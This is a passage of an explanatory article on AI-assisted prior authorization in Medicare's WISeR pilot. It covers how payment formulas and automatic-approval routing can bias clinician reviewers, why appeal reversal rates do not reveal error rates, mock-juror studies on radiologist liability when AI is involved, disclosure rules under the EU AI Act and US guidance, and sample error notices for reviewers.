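CMS chose services that it considers prone to fraud or overuse. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) cites a federal inspector general's warning that helps explain why: Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years. CMS also points out that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection, so a wrong approval can harm a patient as well as waste money.

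### Early approvals and delays

In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved on first submission, and the rate rose to 84% after physician review at the contractor, Cohere Health, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Private Medicare plans fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024, but those requests covered a much wider range of care.

The Texas figures imply that 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first were approved later. If Cohere's physicians were approving requests that the software had not, they were not simply agreeing with it. But some doctors may have supplied missing documents in between, which would make the figures weaker evidence of the physicians' independent judgement.

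Other states look worse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot. EFF reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington, refused more than it approved. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes a March letter in which CMS questioned Virtix's "denial patterns." A high refusal rate is a good reason to audit a sample, but it doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong, because CMS picked services it suspected were overused.

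In Ohio, by contrast, the contractor Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that the company would approve every request automatically until it was. A system that approves everything never wrongly refuses a request, so its specificity is 100%, but it also catches no request that breaks the rules, so its sensitivity is zero.

Many requests also took far longer than three days. One went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, says Washington hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight, and that the University of Washington's hospitals waited 15 to 20 days for replies. It also describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old with severe back pain. Virtix refused his spinal injection on March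 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after his doctor first applied. A count of final decisions would record his case as a correct approval.

CMS said initial data showed that decisions took from less than a day to about three days. Members of Congress replied in a letter published by Representative DelBene's office (2026) that these figures seemed to cover only the time the company took to decide, while a doctor must also wait for a tracking number before submitting a claim. Abe Sutton, who heads the CMS centre running the pilot, told Tahir that it aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care". CMS sent warning letters to four of the six contractors between January and March. Two of them, Genzeon and Zyter, answered that most of the problems came from the rushed start and that they had fixed them.

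The pilot has reduced treatment. In a study published in JAMA in October, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other covered services by 19.5% in the first half of 2026. Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the drop may come from doctors who stopped requesting authorization, and their patients wouldn't appear in any count of wrong refusals.

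The WISeR pilot was still running in early December 2026. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the pilot in place until December 11. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. CMS still plans to expand the pilot, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

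### How payment favours refusals

The companies earn money from refusals that stand and nothing from approvals. CMS's guide calculates the payment for each refusal like this:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare usually spends on the treatment for a patient in that area. The discount is the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare's contractors were already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's scores on measures such as accuracy and speed.

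For a hypothetical treatment with a benchmark of $2,000 and a discount of 10%, the company earns $450 for a refusal with a good quality score and $405 with the worst score.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the design discourages wrong refusals. A company loses the payment if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or appeal. It gets only one payment per patient for a given treatment, however many times it reviews the request, and it bears the cost of those reviews. CMS also audits decisions and can expel a company that performs badly.

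EFF objects that poor scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%. But the cut also applies to payments for correct refusals, so it can exceed what a company earns from wrong ones. Suppose a company correctly refuses 1,000 requests for the invented treatment in a quarter, earning $450,000. It also wrongly refuses 40 requests, and those refusals are never reversed, which adds $18,000. If audits then lower its score from the top band to the bottom one, it loses about $47,000 and ends up worse off.

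Once more than about 111 wrong refusals stand for every 1,000 correct ones, though, the extra income exceeds the largest possible cut, and only a stronger sanction such as expulsion would deter the company. Even in the smaller example, the company keeps the $18,000 if audits don't find the errors.

This money goes to the company, not to the clinician who signs. But the company decides how many cases the clinician gets, how long each one can take and what the screen shows. The clinician may also know which decision earns the company money without being told. The formula creates an incentive, but it isn't evidence that any company has told its clinicians to refuse more.

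### How routing favours agreement

Automatic approval changes which requests a clinician sees. Suppose 200 of 1,000 requests fail the criteria, and the system has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Fails the criteria | Meets the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and sent to a clinician | 160 | 80 |
| Approved automatically | 40 | 720 |

Only 20% of all requests fail, but 67% of those in the clinician's queue do. A clinician who refused everything in the queue would be right about two-thirds of the time but would wrongly refuse 80 patients. One who read more carefully and caught half of those errors would still sign 40 wrong refusals, all of which would satisfy a rule that a clinician must review every refusal.

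The clinician can't correct the 40 wrong approvals, because they never reach the queue. So a clinician who follows this system too readily can err only by wrongly refusing coverage, whereas a radiologist who defers to a mammography tool can either miss a cancer or flag a healthy patient.

Exempting doctors with good records has a similar effect. Under WISeR, a doctor who submits at least ten requests and has 90% or more approved can skip review for at least a year. This spares those doctors a lot of paperwork, but it leaves a higher share of doubtful requests in the queue. If clinicians expect a bad request, they may need less evidence to refuse one, much as radiologists seem quicker to suspect cancer when it is common in the cases they read.

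The wording of the task could matter too. In CMS's guide, the clinician's task is to "confirm" that a request fails the criteria. A clinician may then look only for the criterion that the request fails, but deciding the case from scratch would also require looking for evidence that it passes.

### The case that AI does not deny care

In a 2025 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, 84% of commercial insurers said they used AI tools. Tahir reports that insurers have consistently said they don't use AI to deny prior authorisation requests. CMS goes further for WISeR, stating that a licensed clinician, not a machine, makes any recommendation to refuse.

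This argument is serious because software that only approves requests can shorten the wait for most patients and leave the rest no worse off than under manual review. Jeremy Friese, the chief executive of Humata Health, Oklahoma's contractor, told Tahir that the company's system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval. Such a system also sends the clinician every valid request it fails to recognise, so the clinician has a chance to correct the mistake.

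The weak point is that the clinician knows how the queue works. If the software approves every request that clearly meets the criteria, the clinician can infer, without seeing a recommendation, that the software did not classify the queued requests as clearly meeting them. This is fair evidence about a request, but the clinician can easily count it twice, first as a reason for suspicion and again when reading a summary produced by the same software.

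Doctors in the pilot states suspect that AI is behind some of the refusals. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the refusal of a spinal procedure cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in the neck and received a refusal that referred to the middle of the back. Friese said he hadn't heard of any AI hallucinations. A tired person can make either mistake, so the refusals don't prove that software was responsible. But if the companies followed CMS's rules, a clinician reviewed each decision and should have caught the error by checking the original request.

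A signature doesn't show how long the clinician spent on a claim. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denied claims over two months, using a system that let them sign denials in batches. Cigna replied that the system was simple software for matching codes, not AI, and that it reviewed claims only after patients had received care. The example is still relevant to AI because it shows how little a sign-off can involve when software has already sorted the claims.

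### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

Critics of insurers often quote the share of appeals that succeed. In June 2026, the US health department's inspector general published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), which covers requests for admission to nursing facilities after a hospital stay. In June 2024, the 19 companies it examined, which run Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, refused 12% of these requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed, according to PALTmed (2026), a professional society for long-term care.

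The 95% figure covers only appealed refusals, so it doesn't show that 95% of all refusals were wrong. Members of Congress nearly draw that conclusion in their letter, describing 95% of "denied" requests as overturned without mentioning that most patients never appealed.

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, and patients appeal 100 of the refusals and win 80. If every appeal is decided correctly, 80 of those refusals were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has checked the other 900, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8% (80 of 1,000), if those 900 were all right, to 98% (980 of 1,000), if they were all wrong.

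lowest possible error rate = share appealed × share overturned

highest possible error rate = 1 − share appealed × (1 − share overturned)

Between 17% and 99% of the nursing facility refusals were wrong. Since insurers refused 12% of requests, they wrongly refused between 2% and 12% of all patients who asked.

The true rate of wrongful refusals is probably well below the share of appeals that succeed, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. An earlier report by the inspector general, cited in the congressional letter, found that 75% of appeals against Medicare Advantage refusals succeeded. For a 2022 report, the inspector general's reviewers examined a random sample of refusals and found that 13% of the refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The two reports cover different years, but a gap that large suggests that appealed cases differ greatly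 from the rest. Some patients with strong cases also don't appeal, perhaps because they are too ill or have nobody to help them.

Even the lower limit is uncertain. KFF, a health policy research organisation, points out that an insurer may reverse a refusal so that the appeal doesn't reach an independent reviewer, whose disagreement would hurt the plan's quality rating. A patient may also win by sending a document that the first reviewer never had. Conversely, an insurer can wrongly reject an appeal. HHS OIG found that insurers reversed only 36% of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals, which could mean that the original decisions were better or that the appeals were harder to win.

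Insurers dispute the report on other grounds. The Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for Medicare Advantage, told MedCity News (2026) that the 2024 data were out of date and that plans had since dropped more than 15% of their prior authorisations. The trade group AHIP said the report ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of nursing facilities. Neither point shows how many of the 2024 refusals were wrong.

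We would learn even less about WISeR from appeals. Its patients can't formally appeal a refused request until the doctor has given the treatment anyway, submitted the claim and had it denied, so appeal data would miss patients who give up after the first refusal. Resubmissions would be more informative, and the members of Congress asked CMS for the share of refused requests that it eventually paid. CMS had not released comprehensive data when they wrote in June.

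### The error rate alleged for nH Predict

In 2023, families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They say UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for care too early. They allege an error rate of about 90%, a now-famous figure based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide for planning care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

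We can infer almost nothing about the error rate from these two figures together. Of 100,000 refusals, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. The number of wrong refusals could be anything from 180 to 99,980. Both the alleged error rate of 90% and a rate of 1% would fit the figures.

The inspector general's report gives better data on naviHealth but doesn't settle the dispute. The company handled half of the nursing facility requests and refused 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves, according to the American Hospital Association. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. These were refusals to admit patients, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about ending payment for patients already in care. The high reversal rate also can't show whether the tool was wrong, a reviewer followed it too readily, or the reviewer made the mistake alone.

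To find the error rate, independent clinicians would have to decide a random sample of refusals again without seeing the first decision or the AI's output. The insurer would also need a record of what the AI recommended to find out what the AI contributed.

### Wrong approvals

Hardly anyone complains about a wrong approval. The patient gets the treatment and the doctor gets paid, so the mistake surfaces only if somebody audits the case.

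Medicare's 2026 estimate of improper payments in traditional Medicare was $34.0 billion, or 7.3% of payments, according to KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity*. That includes payments with insufficient paperwork, some of which were for care that patients needed. The estimate is for the whole programme, so a WISeR reviewer can't use it to work out how often the software wrongly approves requests.

CMS says it will audit the companies' decisions, and a company can request records for up to ten claims a year from each exempt doctor. Checking ten claims is enough to catch a doctor who breaks the rules constantly, but will often miss one who breaks them occasionally. If 5% of a doctor's claims fail the criteria, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of containing none of them (0.95¹⁰).

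KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* explains that since March 2026, federal rules have required many insurers to post their approval rates, refusal rates and response times each year. These figures don't measure how often those decisions are wrong. Two insurers could both approve 90% of requests even if one made ten times as many mistakes as the other.

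### What state laws require

Several states have passed laws to keep a person responsible for refusals. Arizona's House Bill 2175 took effect in July 2026. It requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal based on medical necessity, to exercise independent medical judgement, and not to rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 2025, allows only a licensed clinician who is competent in the medical issues involved to make these refusals. It also requires AI tools to take account of the patient's own history and circumstances rather than rely only on group data. Texas's Senate Bill 815, also from 2025, bars automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly".

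These laws prohibit fully automatic refusals, and Arizona's also addresses over-reliance. But a rule against relying "solely" on AI is easy to meet, because a medical director who read the AI's summary, glanced at one page of the record and agreed could say that the decision did not rest on the AI alone. The Texas wording is stricter, though people could still argue about whether software that selects cases and writes summaries has partly made the decision.

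None of the three state laws sets a minimum review time or requires an insurer to measure how often its reviewers catch a wrong recommendation. California requires insurers to review the AI tool's performance periodically, but they don't have to test the people who use it. State insurance laws like these generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans, which come under federal rules, or to WISeR.

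The rate at which reviewers overrule the AI would be a useful start, but only alongside an audit of its recommendations. Suppose reviewers overrule 2% of recommended refusals. They may be doing an excellent job if an audit finds that 2% of the recommendations were wrong, but if it finds that 20% were wrong, they let through at least nine in ten of the errors.

### How far the clinical findings carry over

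TechTarget reports that critics of WISeR argue a clinician's signature is a weak safeguard because of automation bias and heavy workloads. EFF adds that the reviewer needs enough time to assess a request and the authority to overrule the AI. Both arguments draw on research on clinicians who were diagnosing or treating patients, work that differs from insurance review in several ways.

Some of the differences should help the reviewer. Coverage criteria are written down, so a reviewer can check a request against them one at a time. A rule might require that the patient has tried six weeks of physiotherapy, and finding that in a record is easier than judging a faint shadow on a mammogram. The reviewer can also ask for more documents, and in many cases a delay of a few days does little harm.

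Other differences make over-reliance more likely. An insurance reviewer never examines the patient, so they can't catch errors in a summary that an exam would reveal. They also rarely learn what happened to people whose requests were refused. And when most requests in a queue do fail, agreeing with the AI is usually right.

The closest clinical evidence is probably the Pakistani trial of deliberately wrong ChatGPT advice, because its physicians worked from written cases, as insurance reviewers do. The chest X-ray experiment may be relevant too, since radiologists made more false alarms when they knew the AI's result would stay on file. An insurance reviewer who overrules a recommendation leaves a similar record, and may have to justify the extra spending to an employer.

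Wrong recommendations therefore probably mislead some insurance reviewers, but the effect could be quite different in size from the one in radiology. An insurer could measure it by having reviewers decide the same past requests with and without the AI's output, including some requests where the AI's recommendation is known to be wrong. The test would have to use the normal caseload and time limits to match the real job, and count wrong refusals separately from wrong approvals.

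## Liability, records and disclosure rules

Insurance reviewers and radiologists both have a reason unrelated to the patient to agree with the AI. An insurance reviewer who overrules it may have to justify the cost to an employer, and a radiologist who does so may have to justify the decision in court, with the AI's output as evidence.

### When agreeing is the safer choice

Under the decision rule described earlier, a radiologist who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm should order more tests when the chance of disease is above about 2%. Suppose the radiologist also expects a miss to look worse in court if the file shows that the AI flagged the case. If that fear makes a miss feel 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for flagged cases falls to about 1%. Of two patients who each have a 1.5% chance of disease, only the one with a flag on file would get more tests.

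Radiologists have reason for this fear. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 American malpractice cases. Diagnostic errors were involved in 71.3% of radiology claims, compared with 27.6% of claims in other specialties, and recent radiology cases cost an average of $344,197. The chief medical officer of vRad, a remote radiology company, estimates that the average radiologist faces at least one claim every seven years.

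*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports that 21 of 65 surveyed radiologists who used AI to look for bleeding inside the skull felt legally vulnerable when overriding it. One wrote that the tool "could potentially 'frame' me". Hardly anyone surveyed trusted the AI when it conflicted with their own impression, so most of the 21 felt vulnerable even though they didn't trust the AI in those cases.

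Grayson Baird, who studies radiology and the law at Brown University, describes the incentive to agree with AI in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird adds that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

The incentive depends partly on whether the hospital keeps the AI's findings. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions store them permanently with the images. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists raised slightly fewer false alarms when they expected the AI's result to be deleted. But a hospital that deleted its AI outputs could no longer calculate how often they were wrong, or check what the AI had shown a reviewer who missed a cancer.

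When the AI flags nothing, radiologists face a different incentive. A radiologist who still suspects cancer can order more tests at little legal risk, because most claims against radiologists concern a failed or delayed diagnosis. But one who expects a court to excuse a miss that the AI also made may search less carefully.

### How mock jurors judged a miss

Baird, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested both situations in a 2025 study in NEJM AI. They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist, who had missed a brain bleed in the case given to 652 of them and a cancer in the case given to the other 682. Each juror read one of five versions of the case and answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

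The shares below come from AuntMinnie.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also found nothing, and its FOR was 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged the abnormality, and its FDR was 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

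In the brain bleed case, the share of jurors siding with the patient was nearly 17 percentage points higher when the AI had flagged the bleed than when no AI was used, a statistically significant difference. When the AI had missed the bleed, the share was about six points lower than without AI, which could be due to chance. On these results, contradicting a correct AI hurts the radiologist's defense more than sharing its mistake helps, unless jurors also hear the AI's error rate.

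Telling jurors the error rates made them less likely to side with the patient. The share who did fell by 16 percentage points when jurors learned the FOR and by 24 when they learned the FDR. In the cancer case, it fell by only about seven and six points, respectively. With roughly 136 jurors per version, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that jurors may have seen the two conditions, or the harm they caused, as different in severity.

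In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein says that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and that once they learn it makes mistakes, they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicted it. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

### Why an error rate means something different in court

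A radiologist and a juror can draw opposite conclusions from the same false discovery rate (FDR). If the FDR is 50%, half of the tool's flags point to a real bleed, which gives the radiologist a strong reason to look again. But a juror can take the same figure to mean that the tool is wrong half the time, so a radiologist could reasonably have dismissed the flag.

The difference arises because jurors already know the bleed was there, so they are judging whether a competent radiologist could have missed it rather than how likely it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a miss once the abnormality has been pointed out to jurors and they can see it themselves. An AI mark may make the abnormality seem even more obvious. Telling jurors the false discovery rate (FDR) reminds them that the radiologist also sees many marks where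 there is no abnormality.

An FOR of 1% also helps the radiologist because jurors may reason that if such a reliable tool missed the bleed too, the bleed must have been hard to see. That inference can be mistaken, because an FOR of 1% means little unless jurors also know the prevalence of bleeds or the share of them that the tool misses.

The study varied what jurors knew about the AI, so it can't show how they would react to learning that the radiologist had also seen the figures. A patient's lawyer could argue that a radiologist who saw an FDR of 50% and dismissed the flag had knowingly accepted an even chance of a bleed. That argument would be much weaker for a mammography tool, where about 98% of flags can be wrong.

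### Reading once without AI and once with it

In a follow-up published in Nature Health in March 2026, the same group tested whether the order of work affects blame. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the study's invented case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors want to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen bleeding, so they first order a CT scan. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

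The researchers randomly assigned 282 people to one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI's result and then with it. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion every time.

According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it twice. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). Jurors were about 41% more likely to side against a radiologist who had read the scan once, not "almost 50%" as Penn State's announcement said. The share after two readings was close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study, though that study used different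 jurors.

Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, interprets the result to mean that jurors punish doctors who seem to accept an AI finding without scrutiny. That can't be right as it stands, because the radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions. Jurors may have given credit for extra effort, or for forming an independent opinion first. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the second version changed both the number of readings and when the AI's result appeared.

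Two readings take longer, and Bernstein told AJMC that each practice would have to weigh the time against the legal risk. Recording an opinion before the AI's result appears also lets a hospital measure over-reliance on the AI. But the record could hurt a radiologist in court if they first suspected a bleed and then dropped the suspicion because the AI found none. The study did not test that situation, or any case where the AI also missed the bleed.

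vRad uses a third arrangement, which Carey describes. The AI's result comes into play only after the radiologist has signed the report, so it can't influence the first reading. If the report and the AI disagree, a second radiologist reviews the case and can send it back to the first, who decides whether to change the report. Findings that both the radiologist and the AI missed still get through. And some radiologists in the survey on brain bleeds worried about precisely this timing, because an AI result that appears after sign-off could expose them to blame. A hospital that works this way needs to make sure that somebody resolves every disagreement.

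### Limits of the juror studies

Xi and Shroff (2025) note in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that the mock jurors had fewer details than jurors in a real trial. The mock jurors read a short written case, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, see evidence and deliberate. An expert witness might explain that the bleed was tiny, or that the AI often mistakes calcium deposits for blood, and either fact could matter more than whether an AI was involved.

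The jurors were also asked only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A patient normally has to prove that the failure caused the harm too, and a jury then sets the compensation. The results are therefore better evidence of which way an AI output shifts blame than of how often patients would win.

Most malpractice claims settle before trial, so few radiologists will face a jury. The studies could still influence settlements if lawyers expect juries to behave this way. The studies are less relevant where judges decide, as in English clinical negligence cases.

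Both studies concern a missed abnormality. Perhaps their largest gap is that neither covers a radiologist who followed a false alarm and exposed a healthy patient to a harmful procedure. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that an earlier experiment by Tobia and colleagues found potential jurors "surprisingly favorable" to the use of AI in precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the individual patient. That suggests doctors who follow AI advice may fare well with jurors, but it doesn't show how jurors would compare a false alarm with a miss.

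### What the rules require reviewers to be told

A radiologist needs to know how often flagged outputs are wrong, and how often clean ones are, to make a good decision or defend it later. None of the three sets of rules below requires a developer to report those two rates separately.

| Rules | Setting | What they ask for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, including many medical devices | Accuracy, "including its metrics", and help in staying aware of automation bias | Starts December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product |
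| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | Software that advises clinicians, but not software that analyses images | Enough information for clinicians to check a recommendation themselves | Issued in January 2026, not binding |
| US health-record rules | Predictive tools supplied with certified record systems | Measures of validity, chosen by the developer | Adopted in 2024, with a proposal to remove them in December 2025 |

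Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, a high-risk AI system must come with instructions that state its accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. "When appropriate", the instructions must also describe how well the system works for particular patient groups. The article doesn't mention sensitivity, specificity, FDR or FOR. A developer might argue that reporting an AUC meets the accuracy requirement, but an AUC can stay the same while the share of patients flagged rises sharply, as happened in the London screening services.

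The instructions go to the deployer, here the hospital or insurer, which might not pass the figures to its reviewers. *Article 14*, in the same official text, concerns reviewers more directly, requiring the developer to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, interpret its output, overrule it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it misplaces the duty by making the developer enable awareness of automation bias, when the bias arises in the hospital and is also affected by workload and training there. An earlier opinion from the European Parliament called for safe design and training to "overcome" automation bias, while the final article requires only that people stay aware of it. This requirement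 is weak, since wrong advice misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that automation bias occurred often requires knowing the right decision. This objection is weaker in medical imaging, where biopsies and follow-up eventually reveal many of the right answers. Researchers have also measured the bias in experiments across groups of readers. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. Such standards could require developers to test whether wrong outputs mislead reviewers.

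The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires hospitals and insurers themselves to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not appear for two or three years. By then, a hospital that kept only the minimum might be unable to tell whether the AI had flagged the cancer, or to count the case in its false omission rate.

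Few reviewers will benefit from these articles soon, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The second group includes medical devices that need an independent safety assessment. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the amendment left these devices under the high-risk rules.

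Models already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and their makers can keep selling new units. Even so, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission must decide by August 2027 where medical-device law and other product laws give equal protection, so that it can relax the AI Act's requirements. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI. The final duties for a mammography tool could therefore differ from those in Articles 13 and 14.

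In insurance, the list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, as Taylor Wessing notes. It also covers public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare. A private insurer's tool for reviewing individual claims doesn't clearly fit either description.

Developers and the organisations that use their systems must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. The July amendment weakened this duty and states that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. A hospital could comply without telling a radiologist how often their AI tool is wrong.

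In the United States, the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support explains which software isn't regulated as a medical device. To be exempt, software that advises clinicians must let them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The guidance recommends describing the software's logic, data and validation results, but doesn't specify separate rates for false positives and false negatives. By law, the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the guidance doesn't determine what a radiologist must learn about a mammography tool.

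A federal rule known as HTI-1 requires developers of certified health-record systems to give users a set list of facts about the predictive tools they supply, such as a score for a patient's risk of sepsis. The list includes the tool's intended use, how the developer built it, and measures of its validity and fairness on test data. The developer chooses the measures, so the list might include an AUC but nothing about false negatives. A December 2025 proposal would remove these requirements, so a hospital should check whether they still apply before relying on them. State insurance laws on AI mainly govern who may refuse a claim, so they don't require similar disclosures to insurance reviewers.

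## Writing an error notice, training reviewers and testing the result

None of these rules guarantees that reviewers will learn how often flagged and clean outputs are wrong, so a hospital or insurer may have to write its own notice. Suppose a hospital puts "95% accurate; use clinical judgement" beside every mammogram, and 10 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer. The tool's 50 errors per 1,000 women could be 50 false alarms, or 40 false alarms and all ten cancers missed. A tool that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate while missing every cancer. "Use clinical judgement" doesn't help, because the reviewer still doesn't know which outputs to doubt or what to check.

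### A notice for mammograms

A better notice starts with what the tool looks for and what its outputs mean. It then gives the number of wrong outputs of each kind, describes the cancers the tool tends to miss, and sets out what to do before agreeing. Here is one for the invented tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

> This tool looks for signs of breast cancer on today's mammogram. It does not use earlier mammograms or the patient's notes. A flag means that at least one area scored 40 or more out of 100. Most flagged women do not have cancer. No flag means that every area scored below 40. It does not rule out cancer. Of every 1,000 women screened here, the tool flags 108, and 99 of them do not have cancer. It does not flag the other 892, and 1 of them has cancer, so the tool misses one in ten cancers. The cancers it misses here are mostly small, or show only as a slight distortion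 of the tissue. Before you open the tool's output, search both breasts and record whether you would recall the woman. If you then change your answer, write down what you saw on the image that changed it. These figures are for version 3.1 and come from 20,000 women screened here in 2022 and 2023. They count cancers found within two years of screening.

The third paragraph includes "one in ten of all the cancers" because one in 892 sounds safe on its own. The last line lets a reviewer notice when the figures are out of date.

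Reviewers are asked to write down what changed their answer because people sometimes revise a reading purely out of trust in the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for revising a first reading after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, some had overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, but others trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. Having to name something on the image might discourage people from switching out of trust alone, though this is a guess.

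### A notice for coverage requests

The second example uses the invented insurer from earlier, whose system flags 240 of every 1,000 requests and approves the rest automatically:

> This software compares requests for spinal injections with our coverage criteria, using only the documents sent with each request. A flag means the software did not find evidence for at least one criterion, but the patient may still qualify. Requests without a flag are approved automatically, so you will not see them. Of every 1,000 requests, the software flags 240, of which 80 meet the criteria, and approves 760, of which 40 do not. It often wrongly flags requests where the evidence is in a scanned letter. Its wrong approvals are mostly repeat injections requested too soon. Before you agree to a refusal, read the original request as well as the summary, and note the page that shows which criterion the request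 fails. If a document is missing, ask for it. The figures are for version 2.0 and come from a random sample of 600 requests from last year. Two clinicians decided each one again from the full record without seeing the software's result.

A weak version of the notice would be "88% accurate; the clinician makes the final decision". Both statements are true (the software classifies 880 of the 1,000 requests correctly), but the notice leaves out that the clinician sees only flagged requests and that a third of those should be approved.

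In the Tulsa case, a refusal cited numbness that the radiologist had recorded four times as absent. A clinician instructed to note a page would have had to look for it, and would probably have noticed the contradiction.

### Which parts have experimental support

Nobody seems to have tested a complete notice like either of these. The evidence for the separate parts is uneven.

| Part of the notice | Support |
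|---|---|
| What the tool looks for and what its outputs mean | Tutorials improve understanding, but no trial has shown that they prevent wrong decisions |
| Counts per 1,000 cases | Experiments show that counts help people work out a single risk, but not that they improve image reading or coverage decisions |
| Cases the tool tends to miss | Reasoned proposal |
| Recording an answer first | Experiments show less agreement with wrong outputs, sometimes at the cost of less agreement with right ones |
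| Writing down the image finding or page | Reasoned proposal |
| Software version, dates and source of the figures | Reasoned proposal |

### Answering before or after seeing the AI

According to Pesapane, the easiest way for reviewers to guard against anchoring on the AI's answer is to read the images before opening its output. The argument is that a reviewer who already has an opinion will notice when the AI disagrees, while one who starts from the AI's answer may only look for reasons to accept it.

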